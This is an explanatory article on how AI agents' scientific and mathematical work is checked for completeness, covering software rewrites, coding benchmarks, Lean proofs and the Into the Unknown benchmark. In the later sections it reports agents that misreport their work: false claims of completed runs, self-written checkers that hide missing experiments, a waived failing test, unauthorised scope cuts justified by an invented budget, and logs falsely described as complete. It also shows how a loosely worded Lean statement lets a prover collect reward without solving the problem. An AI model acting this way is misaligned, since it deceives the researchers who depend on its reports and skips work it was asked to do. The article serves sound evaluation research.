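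The basic rewrite met this rule with hardly any human help. GPT-5.2 then added new sampling methods, which had no complete counterpart in the old package, and the averages did not reveal a bias in one of the covariance parameters. Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration. This method picks a true value at random from the model's prior (the distribution assumed before seeing any data), simulates data from it, runs the program and records where the true value ranks among the program's draws. Over many repetitions, a correct program produces every rank equally often, but the faulty one produced ranks at one end too often.

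The new samplers had another bug, which inverted the estimated width of each parameter's posterior. They took small steps where they should have taken large ones, and vice versa. The test on the first model still passed because its parameters' posteriors all had roughly the same width. The bug showed up in a model where one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others.

### The same conclusion

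Checking whether a new method reaches the same conclusions as the old one is a suitable test when nobody expects it to reproduce the old numbers. However, this test misses any error that doesn't change the conclusion being checked, even if the error would change the next one.

GPT-5.2 also rewrote bayesm.HART, an extension that models how people's preferences depend on their characteristics. On an example with bank customers, the rewrite's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the original's. The estimated difference between the two customer groups of interest was 1.91 in the rewrite, 2.10 in the original and 0.11 in a simple linear model. A marketing researcher would have drawn the same broad conclusion from either version.

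Yet the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients missed the 0.25 limit. A correlation can't detect a uniform shift or change of scale, because for any positive b,

corr(a + bX, Y) = corr(X, Y).

The agent had used one fixed number in place of a calculation that adapts to the scale of each coefficient. Anyone who used the coefficients to set a price could get the price wrong, although a user who only wanted to know whether the groups differ might never notice the change.

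Requiring a new program to reproduce an old one's output can preserve the old program's flaws. BamSurgeon inserts known mutations into real DNA reads so that researchers can test programs that look for mutations. It then aligns the edited reads to the genome again, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the reads' confidence scores. A team at the company MinosAI used agents to build a replacement, HelixForge, and judged it against the mutations they had asked for rather than against BamSurgeon's output. On one region of one donor's genome, HelixForge was about 60 times faster than BamSurgeon, more than halved the average error in mutation frequency and almost eliminated the pattern.

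A new test can also be wrong. One of the team's checks tested strand balance, meaning whether the reads that carry a mutation come about equally from the two strands of DNA. The check used only a sample of the reads, which caused a false alarm, and the agents changed HelixForge's code although the fault was in the check. Small samples can easily cause false alarms. With eight reads per mutation, at least seven fall on the same strand 7% of the time by chance, so a check of 105 mutations would flag about seven of them.

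The team also found that some output was formally valid but looked artificial to a trained geneticist. They added checks for the patterns responsible, and so put part of the field's unwritten standard into code.

### The agents' own verdicts

Li and colleagues report that in all of the eight projects except HI.SIM, an agent's assessment of its own work was not reliable evidence that the work was complete. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), adds that agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors.

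When the agent wrote the tests, passing them did not show that the software was correct. While Ferguson was building a data-compression library, the agent wrote plausible tests that passed but weren't valid, and Ferguson found the errors by reading the code. In a plotting library, the agent approved charts with overlapping labels and upside-down elements. Ferguson now checks more than 900 test plots by eye.

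The eight projects are not a representative sample. The groups volunteered work they had already done, so abandoned projects are mostly missing, though two groups mention failed attempts in 2025. The groups reported their own results, and the coordinators did not reproduce all of them. Both coordinators work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and OpenAI staff took part in three of the projects. These ties are a reason for caution about the speedups and labour savings. The finding on self-assessment is more credible because it doesn't help to sell agents, but it is based partly on models that are now old, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

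### Repairs that depend on the science

In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on the same set of repairs. The benchmark has 119 tasks from 98 software projects in 20 scientific fields. The agent receives the code, a description of the problem, the scientific definitions it needs and some public tests. It then submits a repair that must pass private tests. The private tests change the scale, boundary conditions or input order to check whether the agent has fixed the underlying problem or only the example it was shown.

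Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, had the best result, passing every private test on 47.9% of the tasks. Its average score was 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the private tests. Nearly all of its repairs would have looked finished to someone who ran only the public tests.

In one task, the software has to project a map of numbered brain regions onto the surface of the brain. The right method takes the most common label among neighbouring points and leaves missing points blank. A programmer might instead average the neighbouring numbers, as one would with temperatures, but the average of 3 and 5 is 4, and region 4 may be somewhere else in the brain. In another task, an engineering program must recognise when a structure is unstable rather than return a plausible displacement for it.

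Xu and colleagues examined the failed repairs by hand and assigned each to one cause. The table shows the three agents that solved the most tasks.

| Cause of failure | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| Scientific principle not extended to new cases | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| Repair covered only part of the system | 21 | 19 | 21 |
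| Repair addressed only the visible symptom | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Run did not complete properly | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For each of these agents, the two scientific causes account for just over half of the failures. Most of the rest are ordinary engineering mistakes, such as correcting one module but not the modules that depend on it. Opus 5 did best (65%) on tasks where it had to find the cause of a scientific discrepancy, and worst (28%) on tasks where it had to connect several parts of a program. However, there were only 18 tasks of the second kind, and whether a failure counts as a missing concept or an incomplete repair is partly a matter of judgment.

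Giving agents more scientific knowledge may not always improve their results. Xu and colleagues tested two agents on 91 tasks, with and without extra scientific guidance such as equations, expected properties and expert diagnoses. With the guidance, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 21 tasks instead of 15, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 instead of 33. Some of the guidance seems to have led the stronger model to settle on an explanation too early.

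Both changes could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the guidance and twelve only without it. If the guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. For DeepSeek-V4-flash, the split was nine to three, which would occur about 15% of the time. Agents in both conditions had the definitions each task required, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do if they had to find the definitions themselves.

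### Passing the tests and being merged

A repair can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. They will have to read, extend and fix the code for years, so they also expect documentation, new tests and a style that matches the rest of the project. Accepting a change into the project is called merging it.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared automated tests with manual review. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

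Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that making these four acceptable would take 26 minutes on average, so the agent had done much of the work. None of the four could be merged, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 50%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who might have been more or less strict. The model is now long out of date, and the comparison is useful mainly because it assessed separately whether code passed the tests and whether it could be merged.

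Since then, maintainers have written their standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In version 1.1, as described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a project's code and one reported problem. Graders then apply hidden tests and a rubric by the project's maintainers, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. The agent therefore has to infer many of the requirements from the surrounding code.

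Some requirements are blocking, which means that a submission that fails one of them scores zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average over the rubric:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is the result on item i and wᵢ is its weight. An average score of 45% is therefore not the share of submissions that a maintainer would merge. Since no submission can score more than 100%, at least 45% of them must have cleared the blocking requirements, but some of those may have lost marks elsewhere.

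Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raised the standards for correctness and design. It also made the tasks larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
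| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the highest score in its comparison. These results are far better than METR's in 2025, but the tasks and grading differ too much to measure the improvement.

The six models in the table scored within 8 points of each other on the old version, but their scores span nearly 22 points on the new one. Stricter standards could produce this wider gap even between models of similar skill, because a single blocking failure results in a score of zero. Suppose one model meets each requirement 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, independently. With five blocking requirements, they would meet all of them 77% and 59% of the time. With fifteen, the figures would be 46% and 21%. Larger tasks will also have contributed to the drop in scores, so the stricter standards don't fully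 explain it.

A maintainer can also turn down code that meets every technical standard. Ewels used agents to rewrite FastQC, another quality-control program, in Rust, and the new version ran three times as fast. The original author, Simon Andrews, did not want it to replace the existing Java program. Ewels then used agents to achieve the same speedup in the Java code and contributed the changes to the original project.

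## Checked proofs and the statement they prove

Mathematics has a clearer standard for when work is finished than any of these software projects. A proof is complete when every step follows from accepted assumptions, so nobody has to choose a tolerance or a sample of test inputs. Computers can now check the steps, but they can't check whether the proof establishes the theorem somebody wanted.

### What Lean checks

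Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its main library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems from many areas of mathematics. A Lean proof begins with a formal statement, a sentence made entirely of terms that Lean or the author has defined. The author, who may be an AI agent, then writes the proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary inferences, and a small part of the program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one.

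The proof also has to start from acceptable assumptions. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* allows three axioms: the axiom of choice and two technical rules about when things count as equal. A command lists the axioms a proof depends on, including any the author has added and the placeholder "sorry" if it was used to skip a step.

The kernel can have bugs, like any software. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described one in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. To guard against such bugs, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Two versions are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

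A successful check therefore establishes that

axioms ⊢ S,

where S is the formal statement and ⊢ means that what is on the left proves what is on the right. It doesn't establish that S means what a mathematician intended. The Lean community's guide warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and that defining a statement is not the same as proving it. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the author of an early claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis admits to having misunderstood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. The same person promised that a rebuilt version would prove the hypothesis and not just define it.

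### One equation, several mistakes

A well-known puzzle asks for positive whole numbers a, b and c such that

a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) = 4.

The puzzle looks like a school exercise, but the numbers in its smallest positive solution have about 80 digits. If the person writing the formal statement forgets to require positive numbers, the puzzle becomes easy. The numbers 11, 4 and −1 then solve it, because 11/3 + 4/10 − 1/15 = 4.

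A statement can include that condition and still be wrong:

∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) = 4

This means that there are positive natural numbers a, b and c that satisfy the equation. But when Lean divides one natural number by another, it drops the remainder. The numbers 8, 1 and 1 are therefore a solution, since 8/2 is 4 and 1/9 counts as 0. A correct version would first convert the numbers to fractions. An agent rewarded for any proof that Lean accepts would get full reward for giving 8, 1 and 1.

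Division by zero causes a different mistake. In Lean, every division must have a result, so by convention x/0 = 0. For positive a, b and c, the left-hand side of the equation is never less than 3/2. Suppose the formal version of this theorem also allows zeros. On paper the change does no harm, because mathematicians ignore cases in which a denominator is zero. In Lean, a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 give 1/0 + 0/1 + 0/1 = 0, so the formal version is false even though the theorem is true.

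Some AI systems write the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and proves it. A separate checker verifies every step of the proof, but it can't verify that the Lean statement matches the original problem. A similar problem arises when a model drafts the rubric for grading research.

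### The Erdős problems

Google DeepMind tested how often an AI's correct answers address the right question. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the unsolved problems Paul Erdős left behind. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 problems that the site listed as open to Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia worked in ordinary mathematical language, not Lean, and returned 212 answers that its own checks had marked as potentially correct.

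Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found the other 12 ambiguous. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 proved a different statement, often a trivial one.

Most of the 50 came from conventions about terminology. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain technical terms, but the researchers had not given Aletheia these explanations, and it often used another legitimate meaning. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition. The result therefore partly reflects the test's design, and the model is now old.

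The figures also don't show that Aletheia misread most of the problems. It is more likely to find a correct proof when a problem has an easy unintended reading, so such problems will be overrepresented among the 63. Suppose, as an invented example, that one problem in ten has such a reading, and that an agent solves 60% of those but only 2% of the rest. Out of 700 problems, it would correctly answer the wrong question 42 times and the right one about 13 times, even though nine problems in ten had no easy unintended reading. As with the scoring bug discussed earlier, a rare fault can account for most of the successes.

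Problem 75 shows how a small error in a problem's statement can lead to a proof of the wrong problem. It concerns the chromatic number of a graph, which is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two linked points share a colour. Erdős asked whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity) even if every large finite piece of it contains many points with no links between them. Aletheia proved that it can, using a short argument from a theorem published in 2020. Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem.

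Feng and colleagues explain the missing condition, that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ points, in a stronger version of the problem. This version asks that every piece with n points contain at least a fixed fraction of n points without links. Aletheia's solution takes a very large ordered set, makes a point of each pair (x, y) with x < y, and links (x, y) to (y, z). One can find unlinked points in a finite piece by randomly dividing the elements of the set into groups A and B, then keeping only the pairs whose first element is in A and whose second is in B. No two of these pairs are linked, because their shared element y would have to be in both groups. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so some division keeps at least n/4 of them.

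That part of the argument works for an ordered set of any size. But the proof that the graph needs ℵ₁ colours requires the set to have more than ℵ₁ elements, which gives the graph too many points. The missing condition would have ruled out this solution. A Lean version of the proof would have passed if the formal statement had copied the 1995 wording.

Even an answer to the intended question may add little. Of the 13, five were existing solutions that Aletheia found in the literature and three were rediscoveries. The other five seemed to be new, but three solved only part of a problem, and none was substantial enough for a research paper. One of the rediscoveries, problem 397, was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues spent the most time on the last step, searching the literature and working out what each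 problem was supposed to mean.

### Settling the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's formal version amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

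The statement excludes the negative even numbers because the zeta function is zero at all of them, and it would be false without this exclusion. It also excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean assigns it a value.

A contributor added this statement to the library "just for fun" years before the proof, so it was not written to suit the proof. The change was titled *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) also described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before Alpöge's work.

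Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Their joint declaration, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), explains what they had checked:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib.
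- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- The community had put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- Several proof checkers, including Lean's own kernel, had accepted the exported proof.

The third check deals with the kind of mistake in the puzzle above. Alpöge's code could have contained a subtly different definition somewhere in its 175,187 files, and no reader would have found it. The separate file depends only on Mathlib, so people needed to understand only its short statement and the definitions behind it. The tools then compared that statement with what the code proved.

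Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he also tested whether the proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a useful test of a definition, since a statement that is true only through a quirk in Lean will usually fail to imply what the real theorem implies.

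The Riemann hypothesis is far harder than the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved, but its meaning was easier to settle. Many mathematicians had studied it for more than a century, and someone had already translated it into Lean. Few people had read an obscure Erdős problem closely enough to notice a missing condition.

People also set the aim here. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach, although Claude proposed important ideas for combining existing methods and was well ahead of Alpöge by the end. Finding a proof involves choosing many smaller goals, such as which intermediate result to prove next, so the success is good evidence that Claude can help set such goals. An intermediate goal is a poor one if the rest of the proof doesn't follow from it, but no similar test applies to the choice of the final theorem.

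### Who chose OpenAI's problems

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt to solve the problem fully even if it was open.

Many of the targets were questions that specialists had long considered important. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. It also greatly lowered the upper bound on the number of steps needed to multiply two large N-by-N matrices, from about N^2.37 to about N^2.25. Easy problems or convenient wording can't explain these results.

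OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a *Scientific American* report in which several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions behind the results. Those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this.

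If the model did pose some of the problems, that would be evidence that it can set a mathematical goal. But OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can judge the full set. If a model posed a thousand questions and solved only the forty easiest, readers who saw just those forty would think it much better at choosing questions than if they saw all thousand. A fairer test would record every question before the model tried to answer it and ask specialists which were worth answering.

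Specialists may value the results very differently from OpenAI. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field and found only seven relevant. That is one person's opinion of a small part of the release, but a Lean check could not have shown which seven were relevant.

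OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised another 14, partly to clarify what they claimed and which conditions they assumed. At release, only 127 of the 372 main results came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

Commercial competition also influenced the choice of problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI applied its model to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. After OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter objecting to the use of open problems as a benchmark. They warned that this practice could close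 off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

Their objection treats the number of solved problems as a proxy for useful ideas. Mathematicians have valued hard problems partly because attempts to solve them usually produced ideas that others could use. A 17-million-line proof may contain such ideas, but people still have to extract them, and Alpöge acknowledges not fully understanding some of the proof's methods. Still, settling a question is valuable to anyone whose work depends on the answer, and many published theorems assumed that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

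Definitions are harder to test than problems, because a definition can't be true or false. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime number. If they did, 6 could be written as a product of primes in endlessly many ways (2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on), and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation would need an exception. Lean would accept correct proofs under either definition. Mathematicians prefer the usual one because it makes later theorems simpler, which they could only learn by trying to prove them. Neither the Riemann proof nor OpenAI's results show how well a model chooses definitions, because the main ones were already in place.

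## Deciding when the work is finished

A mathematician knows that a Lean proof is complete when the kernel accepts it. Most research has no such signal, so somebody has to decide when to stop, and an agent working alone usually decides for itself. To decide well, it needs a definition of done, meaning the conditions the result must meet and the files it must deliver. A researcher can write that definition in advance, but the agent must still judge whether its work satisfies it.

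### How an agent stops

A typical harness ends the run when the model sends a reply with no command. A harness can also stop an agent at a time or spending limit, or keep restarting it until an outside test passes.

Relaunching the agent is a technique from software engineering, where programmers call it the Ralph Wiggum loop. In Lee and colleagues' study, the loop ended when the agent judged its own submission complete, or after five rounds. Relaunching gives the agent more chances to notice a gap, but the agent still decides whether there is one.

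The extra rounds help more when the agent's reviews are independent of each other. If one review has a 40% chance of finding an omission, five independent reviews have a 1 − 0.6⁵ chance, or about 92%. But if every review relies on the same faulty check, five reviews may find no more than one review would.

### A checker with the same gap as the code

In one of these runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of kernels (a type of mathematical function) at two settings, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7. But the launcher it wrote to start the experiments listed the four families only at n_k = 7. Later it wrote a checker to see whether every experiment had finished. The checker took its list of 41 experiments from the launcher, found all 41 results and printed "41/41", even though the agent had never scheduled the four experiments at n_k = 6.

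Let P be the set of planned experiments, L the set on the launcher's list and D the set that finished. The agent needed to know whether

P ⊆ D,

meaning that everything in the plan had finished. The checker tested whether L ⊆ D. The four missing runs were in P but not in L, so their absence could not make the check fail. If the rest of the plan was on the list, the agent had really finished 41 of 45 runs. It went on trusting the checker in later reviews. A list written directly from the plan, without using the launcher, would have shown the gap at once.

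Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a quantum computing project. The task required results for eight combinations: four test systems, each on two hardware layouts, A and B. Its script listed all eight but checked only for the four on layout B, and the model then marked all eight as passed. For two of the layout A combinations, it had replaced the computationally demanding runs with an argument that the results would match existing ones. The argument may well be correct, but the task required logs of actual runs.

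Agents also spent much effort on checks that have little to do with the science. They repeatedly confirmed that the PDF compiled, that no placeholder text remained and that every figure file existed. After a round of such checks on an imaging project, Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "verified completeness at every level a judge could check", but the paper still lacked the mathematical derivation behind its main claim.

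Even a working check is useless if the agent can overrule it. One agent wrote a test to compare two versions of a formula and set the largest acceptable difference at 0.0001. The difference came to 0.0001185 and the test printed "FAIL". The agent attributed this to rounding in the output file and declared the formula validated. The difference was probably harmless, but the agent waived its own limit as soon as a result exceeded it, much as the RustQC agent called its remaining differences acceptable.

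### Fifteen directions with the conditions stated

These runs come from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or former ties to US national laboratories, supplied 15 unpublished directions for follow-up work on their own papers. The subjects include quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. Eight of the original papers date from 2024 or earlier, and most of those are well cited. The other seven date from 2026.

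Some directions involve developing a better method, such as one that needs fewer random samples to train a model of forces between atoms. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, or where a theory of plasmas stops predicting the results of detailed simulations. For the exploratory ones, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

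Each scientist also specified what a successful follow-up would have to show. An AI agent turned these answers into detailed instructions and rubrics, which the scientists corrected. The instructions disclosed every condition in the rubrics, which fall into three groups:

- Integrity: the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and its numbers can be traced to the logs.
- Completeness: the agent has handed over everything the task required.
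- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

For each group k, the grade depends on the share of rubric items that the submission passes:

p_k = items passed in group k / all items in group k.

Under strict grading, a submission meets the condition only if p_k = 1, and it must meet all three conditions to be valid. Lee and colleagues also report a looser grade that requires p_k ≥ 0.9.

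The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access, and no time limit. The scientists advised on computing power, and six of the projects received a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Nine agents attempted every direction, producing 135 submissions in about 1,943 hours of running time, an average of 14 hours each.

None of the 135 submissions was valid. The table gives how many of each agent's 15 submissions met each condition. It leaves out strict sufficiency, which no submission achieved.

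| Agent | Integrity, all items | Integrity, 90% of items | Completeness, all items | Completeness, 90% of items | Sufficiency, 90% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
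| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, met both the integrity and the completeness conditions in full. Even at the looser 90% level, at most eight of the 135 submissions could have met all three conditions (four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol). This is an upper limit because an agent can't have more submissions that meet all three conditions than submissions that meet the one it met least often.

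### What the submissions got wrong

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The next table separates the three agents that passed it at least once from the six that never did. A submission can appear in several rows.

| Integrity failure | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 (45 submissions) | The other six agents (90 submissions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 10 | 80 | 90 |
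| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 8 | 77 | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 7 | 61 | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The three stronger agents had no misreported baselines or misleading comparisons, and far fewer mismatches between paper and code. Misuse of held-out data fell less, from 20% of submissions to 11%. An agent can easily make this mistake without noticing, by looking at a test score and then changing something. The instructions often named the methods to compare with, so the lack of misreported baselines is little evidence that agents would choose a good baseline themselves.

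A paper can fail an integrity check without any deception. An agent may plan to run ten seeds and write that in the paper, then run only five and forget to update the text. Readers would be misled either way, but better record-keeping would fix a forgotten update, while an agent that invents results needs different training or closer supervision.

On the other two conditions, the most common fault was inadequate files and records, which affected 128 submissions. The instructions required a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and a record of everything the agent had tried. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a result came from a typical run or the best of twenty. In addition, 120 submissions did not follow the required method or protocol, 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation, and 83 missed the scientist's targets. More submissions therefore failed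 on procedures that the instructions spelled out than on the scientific result, which nobody could have guaranteed.

### Stopping short of a known requirement

To find out why the agents stopped where they did, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs chosen at random from 105 submissions. The full study has 135 submissions, and the scores and failure counts above cover all of them. Lee and colleagues say the 64 runs span all nine agents, but the audit probably doesn't cover the two newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Seven agents with 15 papers each would produce 105 submissions, and several passages seem to describe an earlier version of the study without those two agents. In one passage, GPT-5.6 Sol is described as the only agent with any submission that passed the integrity check, which is no longer true.

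The audit found three recurring behaviours, and many runs showed more than one. In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently, as in the "41/41" case. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope without permission, replacing required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim.

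GPT-5.6 Sol showed the second behaviour. Its method beat the baseline on an 80/20 train-test split of the data, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also needed too much data and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its experimental records were complete.

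Reporting a failure openly is good scientific practice, and a method that doesn't work may not be fixable. Lee and colleagues accept that negative findings are legitimate, but object to the agent's decision to stop pursuing an aim it had been given. It is hard to tell from a log whether an agent reached a legitimate negative finding or abandoned its aim. GPT-5.6 Sol made substantial efforts before it stopped, and a human researcher might also have concluded that the idea was a dead end. But the agent had no deadline and could have tried a different approach. The agents in the shadow evaluations also stopped early, with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

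Scope reduction is clearer in a project on radiation damage in metals. The agent had to design a formula for combining two models of the forces between atoms, and show that simulations using it stayed stable at higher energies than those using the existing formula. The first batch of 48 simulations ran slowly, so the agent stopped it and started a smaller one. Later it wrote that it had "budget for only ~25-30 cascades total", although nobody had set such a limit. It then decided to support its claim of stability by explaining why the new formula should be more stable, instead of measuring whether it was. It eventually ran a few simulations at higher energy, but both formulas remained stable, so the results showed no advantage for the new one.

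This kind of substitution changes the research goal but barely changes its wording. The paper still claims better stability, but the evidence is now an argument about a mechanism. A specialist might accept a smaller experiment, and would usually discuss it with the person who asked for the work. These agents worked alone, so they had to either do everything or cut something without approval.

Some reductions are sensible. In a project on choosing where to take measurements, Opus 4.8 ran the simplest baseline once for each test function, although the protocol called for ten runs with different seeds. That baseline measures on a fixed grid, so all ten runs would have given the same result. Few specialists would object to a single run with a note explaining the reason. But the agent also falsely described its logs as complete, with ten seeds for every method.

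The drift towards easier work also appears in earlier systems. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of six agents produce a machine-learning paper without human help. When the planned method was hard to implement, the agents tended to drift to a simpler one, and they sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. Three attempts broke down during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper, which a conference for AI-written research accepted. Four attempts with models that are now old can show that this drift happens, but not how common it is today.

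This kind of drift can undermine a negative result as well as a positive one. If a simplified method fails, the original may still work, and a paper that reports the failure under the original method's name will discourage others from trying the original.

Giving agents more time doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues compared running times with rubric scores using Somers' D, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the longer run scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower. For different agents on the same paper, D was −0.32 on the direction-specific rubric, so the slower agent scored lower in about two-thirds of the pairs. This result mostly reflects which agents are slow. In the earlier set of 105 submissions, for example, the median run took 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 2.9 hours for the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

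Comparing one agent's runs on different papers is more informative. In that comparison, D was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14), so longer runs were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. But harder projects probably take longer and score lower, which could hide a real benefit from extra time. An experiment that stopped randomly chosen runs early would be a better test of whether extra time helps.

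### All-or-nothing grading

Strict grading, like FrontierCode's blocking requirements, makes a score of zero out of 135 likely even for fairly good work. Suppose a condition has 30 rubric items, and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability. At 84% per item, close to GPT-6 Astra's average on the direction-specific rubric, the agent would pass all 30 only 0.5% of the time and at least 27 of them 27% of the time. Even at 98% per item, it would pass all 30 only 55% of the time. A submission can also fail because the judge wrongly marks a single item as failed.

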